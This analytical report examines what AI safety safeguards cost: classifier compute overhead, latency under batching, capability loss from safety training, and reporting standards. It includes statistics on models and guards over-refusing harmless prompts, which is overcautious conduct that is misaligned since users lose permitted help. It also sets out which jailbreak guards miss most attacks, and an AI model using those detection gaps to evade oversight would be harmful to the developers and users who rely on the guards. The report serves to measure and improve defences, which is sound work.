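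OpenAI has said that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some commercial model launches. It also built a cascade to limit that compute use, and Anthropic spent a year reducing its classifiers' compute overhead from 23.7% to about 1%. Both companies were evidently willing to run compute-heavy safeguards for a while, but their efforts to reduce the overhead suggest that they didn't want to do so indefinitely.

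Outsiders could better track whether a developer keeps allocating compute to its safeguards after launch if companies published how they divide their compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular disclosures, checked by an independent auditor, that list safeguard classifiers as a separate item. In their hypothetical example, 19% of a company's compute goes to serving customers and 4% to classifiers, so the classifiers add about 21% to the compute used for serving.

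## Whether costs measured on small models hold for frontier models

OpenAI and Anthropic can measure a safeguard's overhead on their own models and traffic. Academic researchers mostly test on open models with about 8 billion parameters, often one query at a time. Some of the overhead they find would almost vanish on a model fifty times larger, and some would be just as large.

### Studies that measure safety, speed and cost together

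Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed jailbreak guardrails, which are checks that sit outside the model and can block a prompt or an answer. They measured three costs:

- extra delay = average response time with the guardrail − average response time without it
- memory overhead = peak GPU memory with the guardrail − peak GPU memory without it
- false-positive rate = share of harmless queries that the guardrail blocks

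Many papers leave out the baseline, which is the time the unprotected model takes. Subtracting it gives the delay that a guardrail adds. This delay can be negative, because the model doesn't have to answer an attack that the guardrail blocks. But neither delay nor memory measures compute. For example, SmoothLLM adds no memory in this comparison, although it runs the model several times for each query.

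Wang and colleagues tested thirteen versions of nine guardrails. With no guardrail, nine kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, lowered this the most, to 13.5%, when it checked prompts. It also used the most memory and was among the slowest. Most of the others added no more than half a second to harmless queries. Prompt Guard, a classifier with 86 million parameters, added almost no delay or memory use but missed 59.7% of attacks. Llama itself refused many of those, so only 16.3% of all attacks succeeded. One version of SelfDefend blocked 22.1% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

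They also averaged five scores (two for security and one for each cost) into a single ranking. Prompt Guard came first, and GuardReasoner's prompt check, which was the best at stopping attacks, came last. The ranking weights all five scores equally and gives the worst guardrail on each measure a 0 and the best a 1. Adding one very slow guardrail to the comparison would therefore make all the others look fast. A developer who has spare memory and faces determined attackers might reasonably choose a low-ranked guardrail.

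Zhang and colleagues tested eleven defences on six small open models. They measured token counts and response time on ordinary questions, which resemble a developer's traffic more closely than attacks do. Without a defence, Llama 3.1 8B processed 67 input tokens, generated 504 output tokens and took 12.5 seconds. The table shows the changes from that baseline.

| Family | Defences | Extra input tokens | Output tokens | Response time |
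|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | PPL, which blocks improbable strings of text | 9 | +8% | +8% |
| Check on the output | Llama Guard, Self-Exam | 557 to 722 | 0% to +11% | −1% to +12% |
| Reflection on the input, or added instructions | Six, including Self-Defend and ICD | 41 to 744 | −19% to +26% | −19% to +32% |
| Altered prompts or several rounds | Retokenization, which splits words into unusual pieces | 52 | −9% | −9% |
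| Altered prompts or several rounds | SmoothLLM | 337 | +498% | +502% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that multi-round defences add the most overhead. That conclusion rests on SmoothLLM alone, since Retokenization, the other multi-round defence, made answers shorter. SmoothLLM's overhead was steady across the six models, though, multiplying response time by between 5.8 and 6.1.

In this test, SmoothLLM lowered the share of unsafe requests that Llama answered only slightly, from 7.5% to 7.0%, but the requests didn't contain the strings of odd characters that SmoothLLM was designed to disrupt. Self-Defend lowered the share to 1.5% and added only 8% to the response time, but Llama then refused 17.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 4.8%.

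*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared guards without a model for them to protect. It tested specialised guards, such as Llama Guard, against general models, such as GPT-5.2, that were asked whether a text was harmful. The two main tasks were content moderation, which means recognising plainly harmful requests or answers, and jailbreak detection, which means recognising disguised harmful requests.

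The conference abstract by Waibl and colleagues covers 28 systems from 17 providers. On content moderation, the best specialised guards caught about 95% of harmful texts and the frontier models 94%, but the guards were 5 to 10 times as fast and cost about a tenth as much. On jailbreaks, the frontier models caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the specialised guards, but cost 10 to 50 times as much and took 5 to 10 times as long.

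The full paper extends the comparison to 33 systems. The reversal between the two tasks remains, but some of the gaps have changed a great deal:

| | Content moderation | Jailbreak detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 93–96% for the best systems of both kinds | Median higher for general models on three of four datasets |
| Median false-alarm rate | Similar | 50.4% for specialised guards, 14.2% for general models |
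| Speed | Specialised guards about 5 times as fast | Specialised guards up to 37 times as fast |
| Price | Depends mostly on how the guard is run | Closed frontier models 10 to 100 times as expensive |

Waibl and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that many specialised guards detect the form of an attack, such as a role-play or a coded message, and also flag harmless requests that take that form. The benefit of paying for a large general model is therefore mostly fewer false alarms. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, while GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%.

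### How overhead changes with the size of the model

For a separate classifier, the overhead follows from a simple formula:

overhead = (share of traffic checked × classifier's cost per query) ÷ guarded model's cost per query

A classifier and the model it guards both use 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token. If they process the same text, the classifier therefore increases compute by the share of traffic it checks multiplied by the ratio of its size to the model's. A 4-billion-parameter classifier that checks all traffic adds 100% to the compute of a 4-billion-parameter model, but 1% to that of a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token.

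| Safeguard | 4 billion parameters per token | 40 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter classifier on all traffic | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| The same classifier on 10% of traffic | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Five extra answers to every query | 500% | 500% | 500% |

The last row applies to SmoothLLM and best-of-N. Each extra answer takes as much compute as the original one, so a larger model doesn't reduce the relative overhead. The steady result in Zhang and colleagues' test fits this, although their models were all small. A larger model doesn't reduce the relative overhead of adding a safety paragraph to each answer either.

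The columns show how many parameters the guarded model uses per token. A sparse model that has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token belongs in the middle column, where the classifier adds 10%. Outsiders often can't tell which column applies, because the leading developers rarely publish these numbers.

The relative increase in memory also shrinks as the main model grows, but memory depends on all the parameters, including those a sparse model doesn't use for a given token. At two bytes per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter Llama Guard needs 14 gigabytes. That nearly doubles the 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-parameter model but adds less than 2% to the 800 gigabytes of a 400-billion-parameter one.

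The formula can give a very different result in dollars than in FLOPs. At the prices Waibl and colleagues list, a thousand 500-token answers from GPT-5.2 cost $7. In their test of output checks, GPT-5.2 checked a thousand texts of roughly that length for $0.95, which is 14% of the price of writing them. In FLOPs, a check by the same model should add about 100%. The dollar figure is lower because GPT-5.2's input tokens cost an eighth as much as its output tokens, and a guard processes mostly input.

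This helps the developer only if prompts are short. Anthropic's first prototype also used classifiers as large as the guarded model, but its overhead at list prices was about 89%, because the inputs were so long that the guarded model was also mostly processing input. A developer should therefore apply the formula to its own mix of long and short prompts.

All of this assumes that a small classifier remains good enough when it guards a more capable model. That may be true for plain requests. In *BELLS-O*, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 92.7% of harmful requests, and the 8-billion-parameter version caught 94.9%. Disguised requests are harder. The 3-billion-parameter version of Ministral, a general model, caught 74.4% of jailbreaks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless prompts. The 14-billion-parameter version flagged only 9.7% of harmless prompts but caught fewer jailbreaks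 (68.3%). If a developer enlarges the classifier every time it enlarges the guarded model, overhead won't fall. Anthropic reports an overhead of roughly 1% for Constitutional Classifiers, but it achieved this by sending little traffic to a large classifier, so the result doesn't show that a very small classifier would be enough.

Delay doesn't shrink in this way, because a check that takes a tenth of a second takes just as long before a large model as before a small one, though users may notice it less. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports that 95% of its safety checks finished within 118 milliseconds. That is under 3% of the four seconds or more that large models took in the same study, but 79% of the 150 milliseconds allowed for a roadside check.

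### What a test on one GPU misses

Laboratory tests often process one query at a time. When a GPU generates a single answer, it spends most of its time loading the model's parameters from memory, and it has to load them again for every token. If it generates 32 answers at once, it can use each parameter for all 32 before loading the next. Production systems therefore group queries into batches, which greatly reduces the GPU time needed to generate each answer. Batching saves less time on processing prompts, because the GPU already processes a prompt's tokens in parallel.

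A test without batching can make a guard's overhead look negligible. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama Guard read about 722 extra tokens per query with no visible effect on response time. By the 2-FLOP rule, this takes about 110% as much compute as Llama's own reading and writing. Suppose the guard occupies the GPU for 0.1 seconds. That is less than 1% of the 12.5 seconds an answer takes. But if the GPU writes 32 answers in the same 12.5 seconds, each answer uses only 0.39 seconds of GPU time, and the guard's 0.1 seconds are 26% of that.

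Batching also makes the guard cheaper. Waibl and colleagues ran ten guards on single texts and on batches of up to 512. The median cost per text fell by a factor of 26, partly because they switched to a GPU with a lower hourly price. Batching sped up nine of the ten guards less when the input was a prompt and an answer than when it was only a short prompt.

Batching reversed a price comparison between the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, a general model many times larger. Checking a thousand prompts one at a time with Qwen3Guard cost $0.129, twice the $0.064 charged for gpt-oss-120b. In batches, Qwen3Guard cost $0.004, about a fifteenth of the larger model's price. The price of gpt-oss-120b already reflects batching, because its seller batches requests from many customers. The effect of batching is probably why the full paper no longer describes specialised guards as ten times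 cheaper.

Prompt caching can raise a classifier's relative overhead. When a user continues a long conversation, the developer can store the model's calculations for the earlier part and process only the new text. Suppose a classifier is a tenth the size of the guarded model and the conversation has 20,000 tokens, 18,000 of them cached. The guarded model processes 2,000 new tokens and writes 500. If the classifier has no cache, it processes all 20,500, and the overhead is 0.1 × 20,500 ÷ 2,500 = 82%. If the classifier also caches those 18,000 tokens, the overhead is 10%. A benchmark of single short questions would not reveal the difference.

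When a model streams its answer, users see the text as it is written, so the developer must decide when to check it. Wang and colleagues found that the same guard caused more delay when it checked answers than when it checked prompts, because it had to wait for the full answer. *Trust The Typical* (2026) instead builds a check into vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The check examines unfinished answers in batches and stops the unsafe ones.

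However, repeated checks can multiply the number of tokens a guard processes. A guard that checks a 500-token answer after every 50 tokens, starting from the beginning each time, processes 2,750 tokens, 5.5 times as many as in a single check of the full answer. For a 5,000-token answer, it processes 50.5 times as many. Caching the guard's earlier calculations would avoid most of the extra processing.

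How long the guard takes also depends on what it writes. *Protect* (2025) reports a median of 65 milliseconds until its guard has given a verdict on a text. The system acts on the verdict without waiting for the explanation that the guard writes next. X-Guard writes its reasoning before its verdict, so the user has to wait for both. It took 1.44 seconds per prompt in *BELLS-O*, where the other nine guards in the batching comparison took less than 0.2 seconds.

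Long inputs slow down even a small classifier. PIGuard took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on five of the six datasets in *BELLS-O* and 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which contains long jailbreak prompts collected from real use. Its published average of 0.21 seconds describes neither case well. A developer whose customers paste in whole documents can expect latency closer to 1.1 seconds.

Long reasoning by the guarded model can reduce a guard's relative compute overhead. If the model reads 500 tokens, reasons for 10,000 and answers in 500, a guard that skips the reasoning reads only 1,000 of the 11,000 tokens, which cuts a 10% overhead to 0.9%. The overhead stays at 10% if the guard also has to read the reasoning, and a method that samples several answers has to generate the reasoning again for each one.

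### Safeguards measured under load

A few papers from 2026 come closer to production conditions. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) sent many simultaneous requests to a small safety classifier, GLiGuard, on one A100 GPU. With the fastest software, GLiGuard handled 193.6 requests per second, or about 5 milliseconds of GPU time per request. Half of the requests took more than 480 milliseconds, and one in a hundred took more than 900, because they had to wait for a place in a batch and then for the batch to finish. A developer would need the GPU time per request to work out how many GPUs to buy, and the total time per request to predict the delay users would notice.

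The same test measured how often requests failed, which safety papers seldom report. An older model, GLiNER2, returned errors for 12.95% of requests when it ran on the common PyTorch software. When a guard fails, the developer has to block the query, let it through unchecked or try again, and each choice makes the product worse or less safe.

Even without competing requests, the slowest checks can take much longer than typical ones. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) turns a prompt into a list of numbers and passes that list to a simple statistical classifier. One version had a median time of 41 milliseconds, a mean of 53 and a 99th percentile of 326.

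*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct account of a production decision. It describes a guard for Uber's customer-facing agents that checks each request before the agent acts and each response before the user sees it, so both checks add to the wait. Uber wanted each check to take less than 100 milliseconds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't meet this limit consistently because of network and serving time, so Uber ran open models on its own servers.

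| Model | Median time | Harmless requests approved | Generic attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |

The chosen model has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, and it was faster than the 8-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters. The chosen model also let through about twice as many generic attacks as Qwen3-VL-30B, which Uber accepted partly to save 55 milliseconds per check. The limit on delay therefore affected how much safety Uber got, and a paper that reported only accuracy would not show this. Pal and colleagues report medians in this comparison, and a median of 95 milliseconds gives little indication of how many checks took longer than 100 milliseconds.

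*GLiNER Guard* and *BELLS-O* run only the guard in their tests, so neither measures how many fewer queries a model can serve when it shares hardware with a guard. A developer would need that number to budget for the guard. The closest published figures come from developers themselves, such as OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute being monitored.

### Which figures carry over

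A developer can safely assume that a cost measured on a small model holds for a frontier model only if the method's design fixes that cost. Other costs depend on the guarded model, its users or its servers.

| Cost | What carries over from a small model | What the developer has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of a separate classifier | The classifier's size and the amount of text it reads | Share of traffic checked, and how much text the guarded model processes |
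| Compute of repeated sampling | Number of answers per query | Whether that number still stops attacks |
| Compute of longer answers | Only that the method adds text | Length of answers with and without the method |
| Memory | Space for the classifier's parameters | Working memory at the planned batch size and prompt length |
| Delay | Whether the answer has to wait for the check | Median and 95th percentile under normal load |
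| Refusals | Very little | Refusals on the developer's own traffic |

Refusal rates measured on one model are a poor guide to those on another, even when the models are similar in size. Self-Defend lengthened responses by 8% on Llama 3.1 8B and 7% on Mistral 7B, so the delay on either model would have predicted the delay on the other. But with Self-Defend, Llama refused 17.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts and Mistral refused 80.8%. Self-Defend relies on the model's own judgement of a request, and that judgement differed greatly between the two models on the same prompts.

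A separate classifier classifies a prompt the same way whichever model it protects, so its false-alarm rate should transfer better if the traffic is similar. The rate can still change over time if another company runs the classifier. Waibl and colleagues repeated their moderation tests after about six months and found that Lakera Guard's false-alarm rate on requests had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because the vendor had updated it.

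## Whether a reported capability loss can be trusted

A developer can look up a classifier's parameter count but can only estimate a loss of capability, by testing the model with and without the safety method. Papers that report no loss usually test one or a few small models on a few public benchmarks, often without giving error bars. Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that researchers tend to print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that, after correcting for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. Safety papers often look for differences just as small, because they compare a model with a modified copy of itself.

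### How far two scores differ by chance

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions that could test the same skill. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which measures the typical chance variation in its score, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.26 points. The difference between two such scores, if they are independent, has a standard error √2 times as large, or 1.79 points. Two equally capable models will therefore differ by chance by up to 3.5 points (1.96 standard errors) about 95% of the time.

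This calculation assumes that each model answers its own random set of questions. A safety-trained model and the original normally answer the same questions and agree on most of them. The difference in their scores depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up 4% of 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.04 ÷ 1,000), or 0.63 points, and the chance range narrows to 1.2 points. If 26 answers go from right to wrong and 14 go from wrong to right, the loss is 1.2 points, which is at the limit of that range.

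The table applies both calculations to four common tests, assuming 80% accuracy.

| Test | Questions | Chance range from two averages | Chance range if 4% of outcomes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 7.9 points | 2.8 points |
| MATH500 (advanced mathematics) | 500 | 5.0 points | 1.8 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 3.1 points | 1.1 points |
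| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 12,032 | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |

Readers can't work out the narrower range from two averages. They need to know how many answers changed in each direction, which authors could report in one sentence.

The number of test questions can determine whether a reported loss is distinguishable from chance. RAPO lost 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro. If the test used all 12,032 questions, chance would explain a gap of only about 1.2 points between two separate averages. If it used a sample of 1,000, chance could explain a gap of 4.3 points, so the loss might be noise.

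A finding of no difference also does not rule out a capability loss. If two models score the same on GPQA Diamond and a paper gives only the averages, the safety-trained model could still be almost 8 points worse. Researchers would need about 25,000 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of one point if each model answers different questions. They would need about 3,100 if both models answer the same questions and differ in correctness on 4% of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests with limits fixed in advance. To test a safety method this way, researchers would decide beforehand how large a loss is negligible, and report "no loss" only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies within that limit.

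Even these ranges may be too narrow. Reasoning models generate text partly at random, so the same model can get different questions right on a second attempt. If 15% of outcomes change instead of 4%, the range for 1,000 questions is 2.4 points. Miller recommends collecting several answers to each question and averaging the scores. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and more answers can cut it by at most two-thirds.

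Standard errors can also be too small when they treat related questions as independent. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. Correcting for that would widen a range of 1.2 points to between 2 and 3. These calculations don't include variation between training runs, so a second run of the same safety method might produce a different capability loss.

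### Why rare refusals need live traffic

Refusals of harmless requests follow the same statistics, but on real traffic they are so rare that the samples have to be much larger. Anthropic's final version of Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.073% for the previous generation. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed per system is:

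n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With these two rates, n is about 180,000. One system would refuse about 90 of its conversations and the other about 131.

XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts. A model that answered all of them could still refuse up to 1.2% of similar prompts, 24 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system. The test is still large enough to detect big changes, such as RAPO's 22 additional refusals out of 250.

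A developer can reduce the sample by running both systems on the same stored conversations. About 34,000 conversations are enough if the older system refuses everything the newer one does and more, but the developer still needs about 180,000 if the two never refuse the same conversation. Public collections such as WildChat are large enough, but Anthropic used WildChat to set its blocking thresholds, so the refusal rate there largely reflects the thresholds it chose. Usually only a company with live traffic can measure differences this small.

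### What safety training has done to reasoning

The first measurements of capability loss came from models that didn't write out their reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of the alignment tax to a 2021 paper from Anthropic. In 2022, OpenAI reported mostly reversible losses for InstructGPT. The same year, Anthropic reported that training on human feedback lowered the scores of small models but not of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Both companies were training their models to be helpful as well as safe, so these results don't show how much capability was lost to safety training alone.

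Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. They compared two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of thought about safety. The last column of the table gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

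| Model | AIME 2024 (30 questions) | GPQA (198) | MATH500 (500) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

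DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model with lower scores on all three tests than it had before it was trained to reason. DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight H200 GPUs, so a paper that reported only the training time would have made the method appear to have almost no drawbacks.

The 30.9-point average loss with DirectRefusal is far larger than the roughly 8 points that chance could explain. The evidence for a loss with SafeChain is weaker, because its average loss is 7.1 points and chance could explain about 9. Nearly half of the 7.1 points comes from three AIME questions, since the average gives the 30-question AIME as much weight as the 500-question MATH500. But the loss on MATH500 alone is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and SafeChain also lowered the GPQA scores of two other 32-billion-parameter models, by 1.0 and 8.1 points.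 Some loss is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain. The model that lost 8.1 points, LIMO32B, also gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

Xie and colleagues confirmed the loss on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same series. With DirectRefusal, the model's average score on four tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. Its GPQA score fell to 25.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

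They suspected that the model was learning to imitate text unlike its own, so they had it rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. The average then fell only to 48.7%, which was 9.1 points below the original model. In their abstract, they report this as an improvement of 30.2%, which is the difference in percentage points from ordinary training on the same data. The safety gain was also smaller, with the model responding safely to 91.2% of WildJailbreak's prompts, compared with 98.8% after ordinary training.

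Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, which is oddly low given that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, scored 57.4%. Xie and colleagues limited each model to 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined. A model that reasons at length may have reached that limit before it answered, so its score may partly depend on how briefly it reasons. A safety method that adds a paragraph of analysis could then seem to reduce capability when the model only needed more tokens.

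Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, avoided most of the loss by changing less of the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds to them the product of two much smaller matrices, which it trains. Its most restricted form, in which each small matrix is a single row or column, was enough to teach refusals. On models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA made responses about as safe as full training did and kept reasoning close to the original level. Some scores dropped slightly, such as the largest model's on coding, and the smallest model improved.

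These results are narrower than the paper's title. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested plain harmful requests but not jailbreaks, and their main comparison doesn't include over-refusal. LoRA also lost its advantage when they applied it to an instruction-tuned model instead of a reasoning model.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, restrict training more directly. They collect the model's internal states on general tasks and allow only weight changes that leave its response to these states the same. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, summarizes the loss as under 1% on most tests, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier attempts that such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight loss.

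### A geometric account of the loss

Young offers a theory of why safety training harms some capabilities and not others. At each layer, a language model represents a text as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this d-dimensional space and that each capability has its own direction. Safety training shifts the representation by a distance of at most B. The part of the shift along the safety direction is the gain in safety, and the part along a capability's direction is the change in that capability.

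If α is the angle between the two directions and C is the change in capability, the largest possible safety gain is:

safety gain = C × cos α + sin α × √(B² − C²)

At 90 degrees, the directions are independent, and the model can gain the full amount of safety, B, without changing capability. At 120 degrees, gaining B reduces capability by 0.5B. If training has to leave capability unchanged, the model can still gain 0.87B, which is most of the safety. This would explain why restricted training can do so much better than ordinary training.

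Young defines the tax rate for one capability as cos² α, which is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees. At 60 degrees, however, by the same equation, the largest safety gain comes with a capability gain of 0.5B. Young describes an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which safety gains reduce capability almost one for one. But by the equation, safety and capability rise together at that angle, and losses occur only beyond 90 degrees. The tax rate therefore measures how closely the two are linked, and a developer also needs the sign of the cosine to know whether to expect a loss.

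The theory also predicts how the tax changes with width. Some capabilities may overlap with safety because they draw on the same knowledge, as advanced chemistry does with the synthesis of dangerous compounds. Others overlap only because the model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. The squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d, so the expected total is:

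tax rate ≈ irreducible part + m′ ÷ d

Here m′ is the number of capabilities with only accidental overlap. For 100 such capabilities, the second term is 2.4% at a width of 4,096 and 1.2% at 8,192. If m′ grows in proportion to the width, the term doesn't shrink. Width also grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. For example, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 is about 1.4 times as wide as the 7-billion-parameter version.

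Young ran no experiments. The theory is consistent with several earlier findings, including the small losses from LoRA, but Young doesn't count these as evidence because many similar theories would fit them too. Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across a family of models of different widths. If the tax on a task keeps falling as width increases, the overlap was accidental. If it levels off, some of the overlap is irreducible.

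*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) studied model width, but it can't show how much capability safety training removes, because the eight Pythia models it compared had no safety training. The larger models scored higher on a commonsense reasoning test and lower on a truthfulness test. When Amin divided both scores by the model's width, the correlation between them changed from −0.99 to +0.96. Amin acknowledges that dividing two scores by the same growing number can produce a positive correlation by itself, and offers a second measurement that doesn't use this ratio.

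Huang's and Xie's results allow a crude comparison between two sizes of s1.1, both trained on DirectRefusal. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 71 points and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 43, as the theory might suggest. On GPQA, the smaller model lost less (14 points against 23), but its score had already fallen to the level of guessing and could hardly drop further. Two sizes tested in separate studies can't settle whether larger models lose less. Losses this large may also fall outside the theory, which describes small changes to a model. The theory also covers only average behaviour, and Young expects that making a model resist deliberate attacks would reduce its capability more.

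### An intended loss at Moonshot

The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, because it planned to let anyone download the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company filtered both the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding. In October 2026, Moonshot reported that the released model scored 81.0% on its internal hacking test, while a similar version trained without the filtering scored 90.5%.

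The test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) is demanding. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to take control of the program.

The score may be based on very few tasks, though. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more results from the same test, 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 and 85.7% for a model from DeepSeek. All four percentages match 7, 17, 18 and 19 successes out of 21. A multiple of 21 tasks would also fit, as would a very large number. But if there were 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer after filtering, which could easily be chance. With 42 tasks, the difference would still not be significant. With 63, it would be significant if every task whose outcome changed went from success to failure.

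Moonshot wanted this score to fall, so the loss should be large and hard to reverse. The drop in RAPO's MMLU-Pro score was a side effect, which a developer would want to be small and easy to reverse. If the three attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard, the released model succeeds on about 43% of single attempts and the unfiltered version on about 54%. The released model would then need between four and five attempts, instead of three, to match the unfiltered version's 90.5%. In practice it would probably need more, since the tasks it still fails are likely to be the hardest.

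Deliberately removing one capability can weaken others. Moonshot AI argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, but the filtering may also have made the model worse at that, and may have affected ordinary coding. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* compares the released model's coding scores with those of Kimi K3 and rivals' models. To isolate the side effect, Moonshot would have to run the same coding tests on the unfiltered version.

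### How to state a capability delta

The baseline should differ from the safer model only in the safety method. *SAVeR²* defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop from the same model's score before safety training, which works when that training comes last. For a method that filters training data, researchers need a second model trained without the filter, as Moonshot had. The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of the result, since the new model's hacking score was 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3's but 9.5 points lower than the unfiltered version's. The safer model and its baseline also need the same token limit and number of attempts.

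A paper should report a capability loss with a paired confidence interval and the number of questions tested. For example, if a safety method changes 125 of 5,000 answers from right to wrong and 75 from wrong to right, the loss is 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 1.55 points. If the questions come in related groups, the interval should be calculated with each group, rather than each question, as the unit.

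If the loss is a side effect, the paper should also report how much extra compute is needed to recover it, which is how Leike converts a lower score into overhead. Researchers can add compute by raising the token limit or generating more answers. If the model in this example regains the lost point with 15% more compute per answer, a developer can add that 15% to the method's other serving overhead. If the score never recovers, the paper should report the best score reached and the compute used to reach it.

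## What a cost report must contain for a developer to decide

A developer needs a cost report to include figures for compute, delay and refusals as well as capability loss. Conferences already make authors answer questions about compute, so extending those questions would be an obvious way to get the figures.

### What existing lists ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects without review any paper that omits its checklist of 16 questions. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. *TRL-BENCH* (Pang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that process tables, includes the questions and its answers. On compute, authors must say whether the paper describes the processors, memory and running time "needed to reproduce the experiments". They should also give the compute for each run and the total, and disclose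 whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more compute than the reported experiments.

These requirements all concern experiment cost, so a paper on a new guard could meet them without mentioning how much the guard slows each query. NeurIPS comes closer to adoption cost elsewhere on the checklist, under limitations, where it tells authors to discuss how efficient their algorithms are and how they scale with dataset size. But authors can do this without giving a number, and a developer needs to know how the cost grows with traffic and prompt length.

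Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied what authors do when they have to fill in such a list. In 2020, language-processing conferences introduced a checklist that authors had to complete to submit a paper, but they didn't have to include the information in it. Magnusson and colleagues analysed the anonymous answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021.

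More than half of the submissions were marked yes for describing the hardware and for giving the number of parameters, but fewer than half were marked yes for running time. Running time is the item closest to an adoption cost, since one of the conferences named inference as an example of what to time, although an author who had timed only training could still answer yes. Readers cannot easily measure efficiency themselves when a submission has no code. Among such submissions, 29.8% reported every efficiency item and 21.2% reported none.

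The conferences accepted papers that reported running time 4.3 percentage points more often than the average of 39.4%, the largest advantage for any item. Reporting running time may not be the cause, because careful authors probably report more and also write better papers. At NeurIPS 2019, however, for almost any item on empirical results, papers with a yes answer had a below-average acceptance rate. On a five-point scale, reviewers' reproducibility scores were only 0.04 above average for papers with a yes answer, although papers with code scored 0.30 higher than papers without it.

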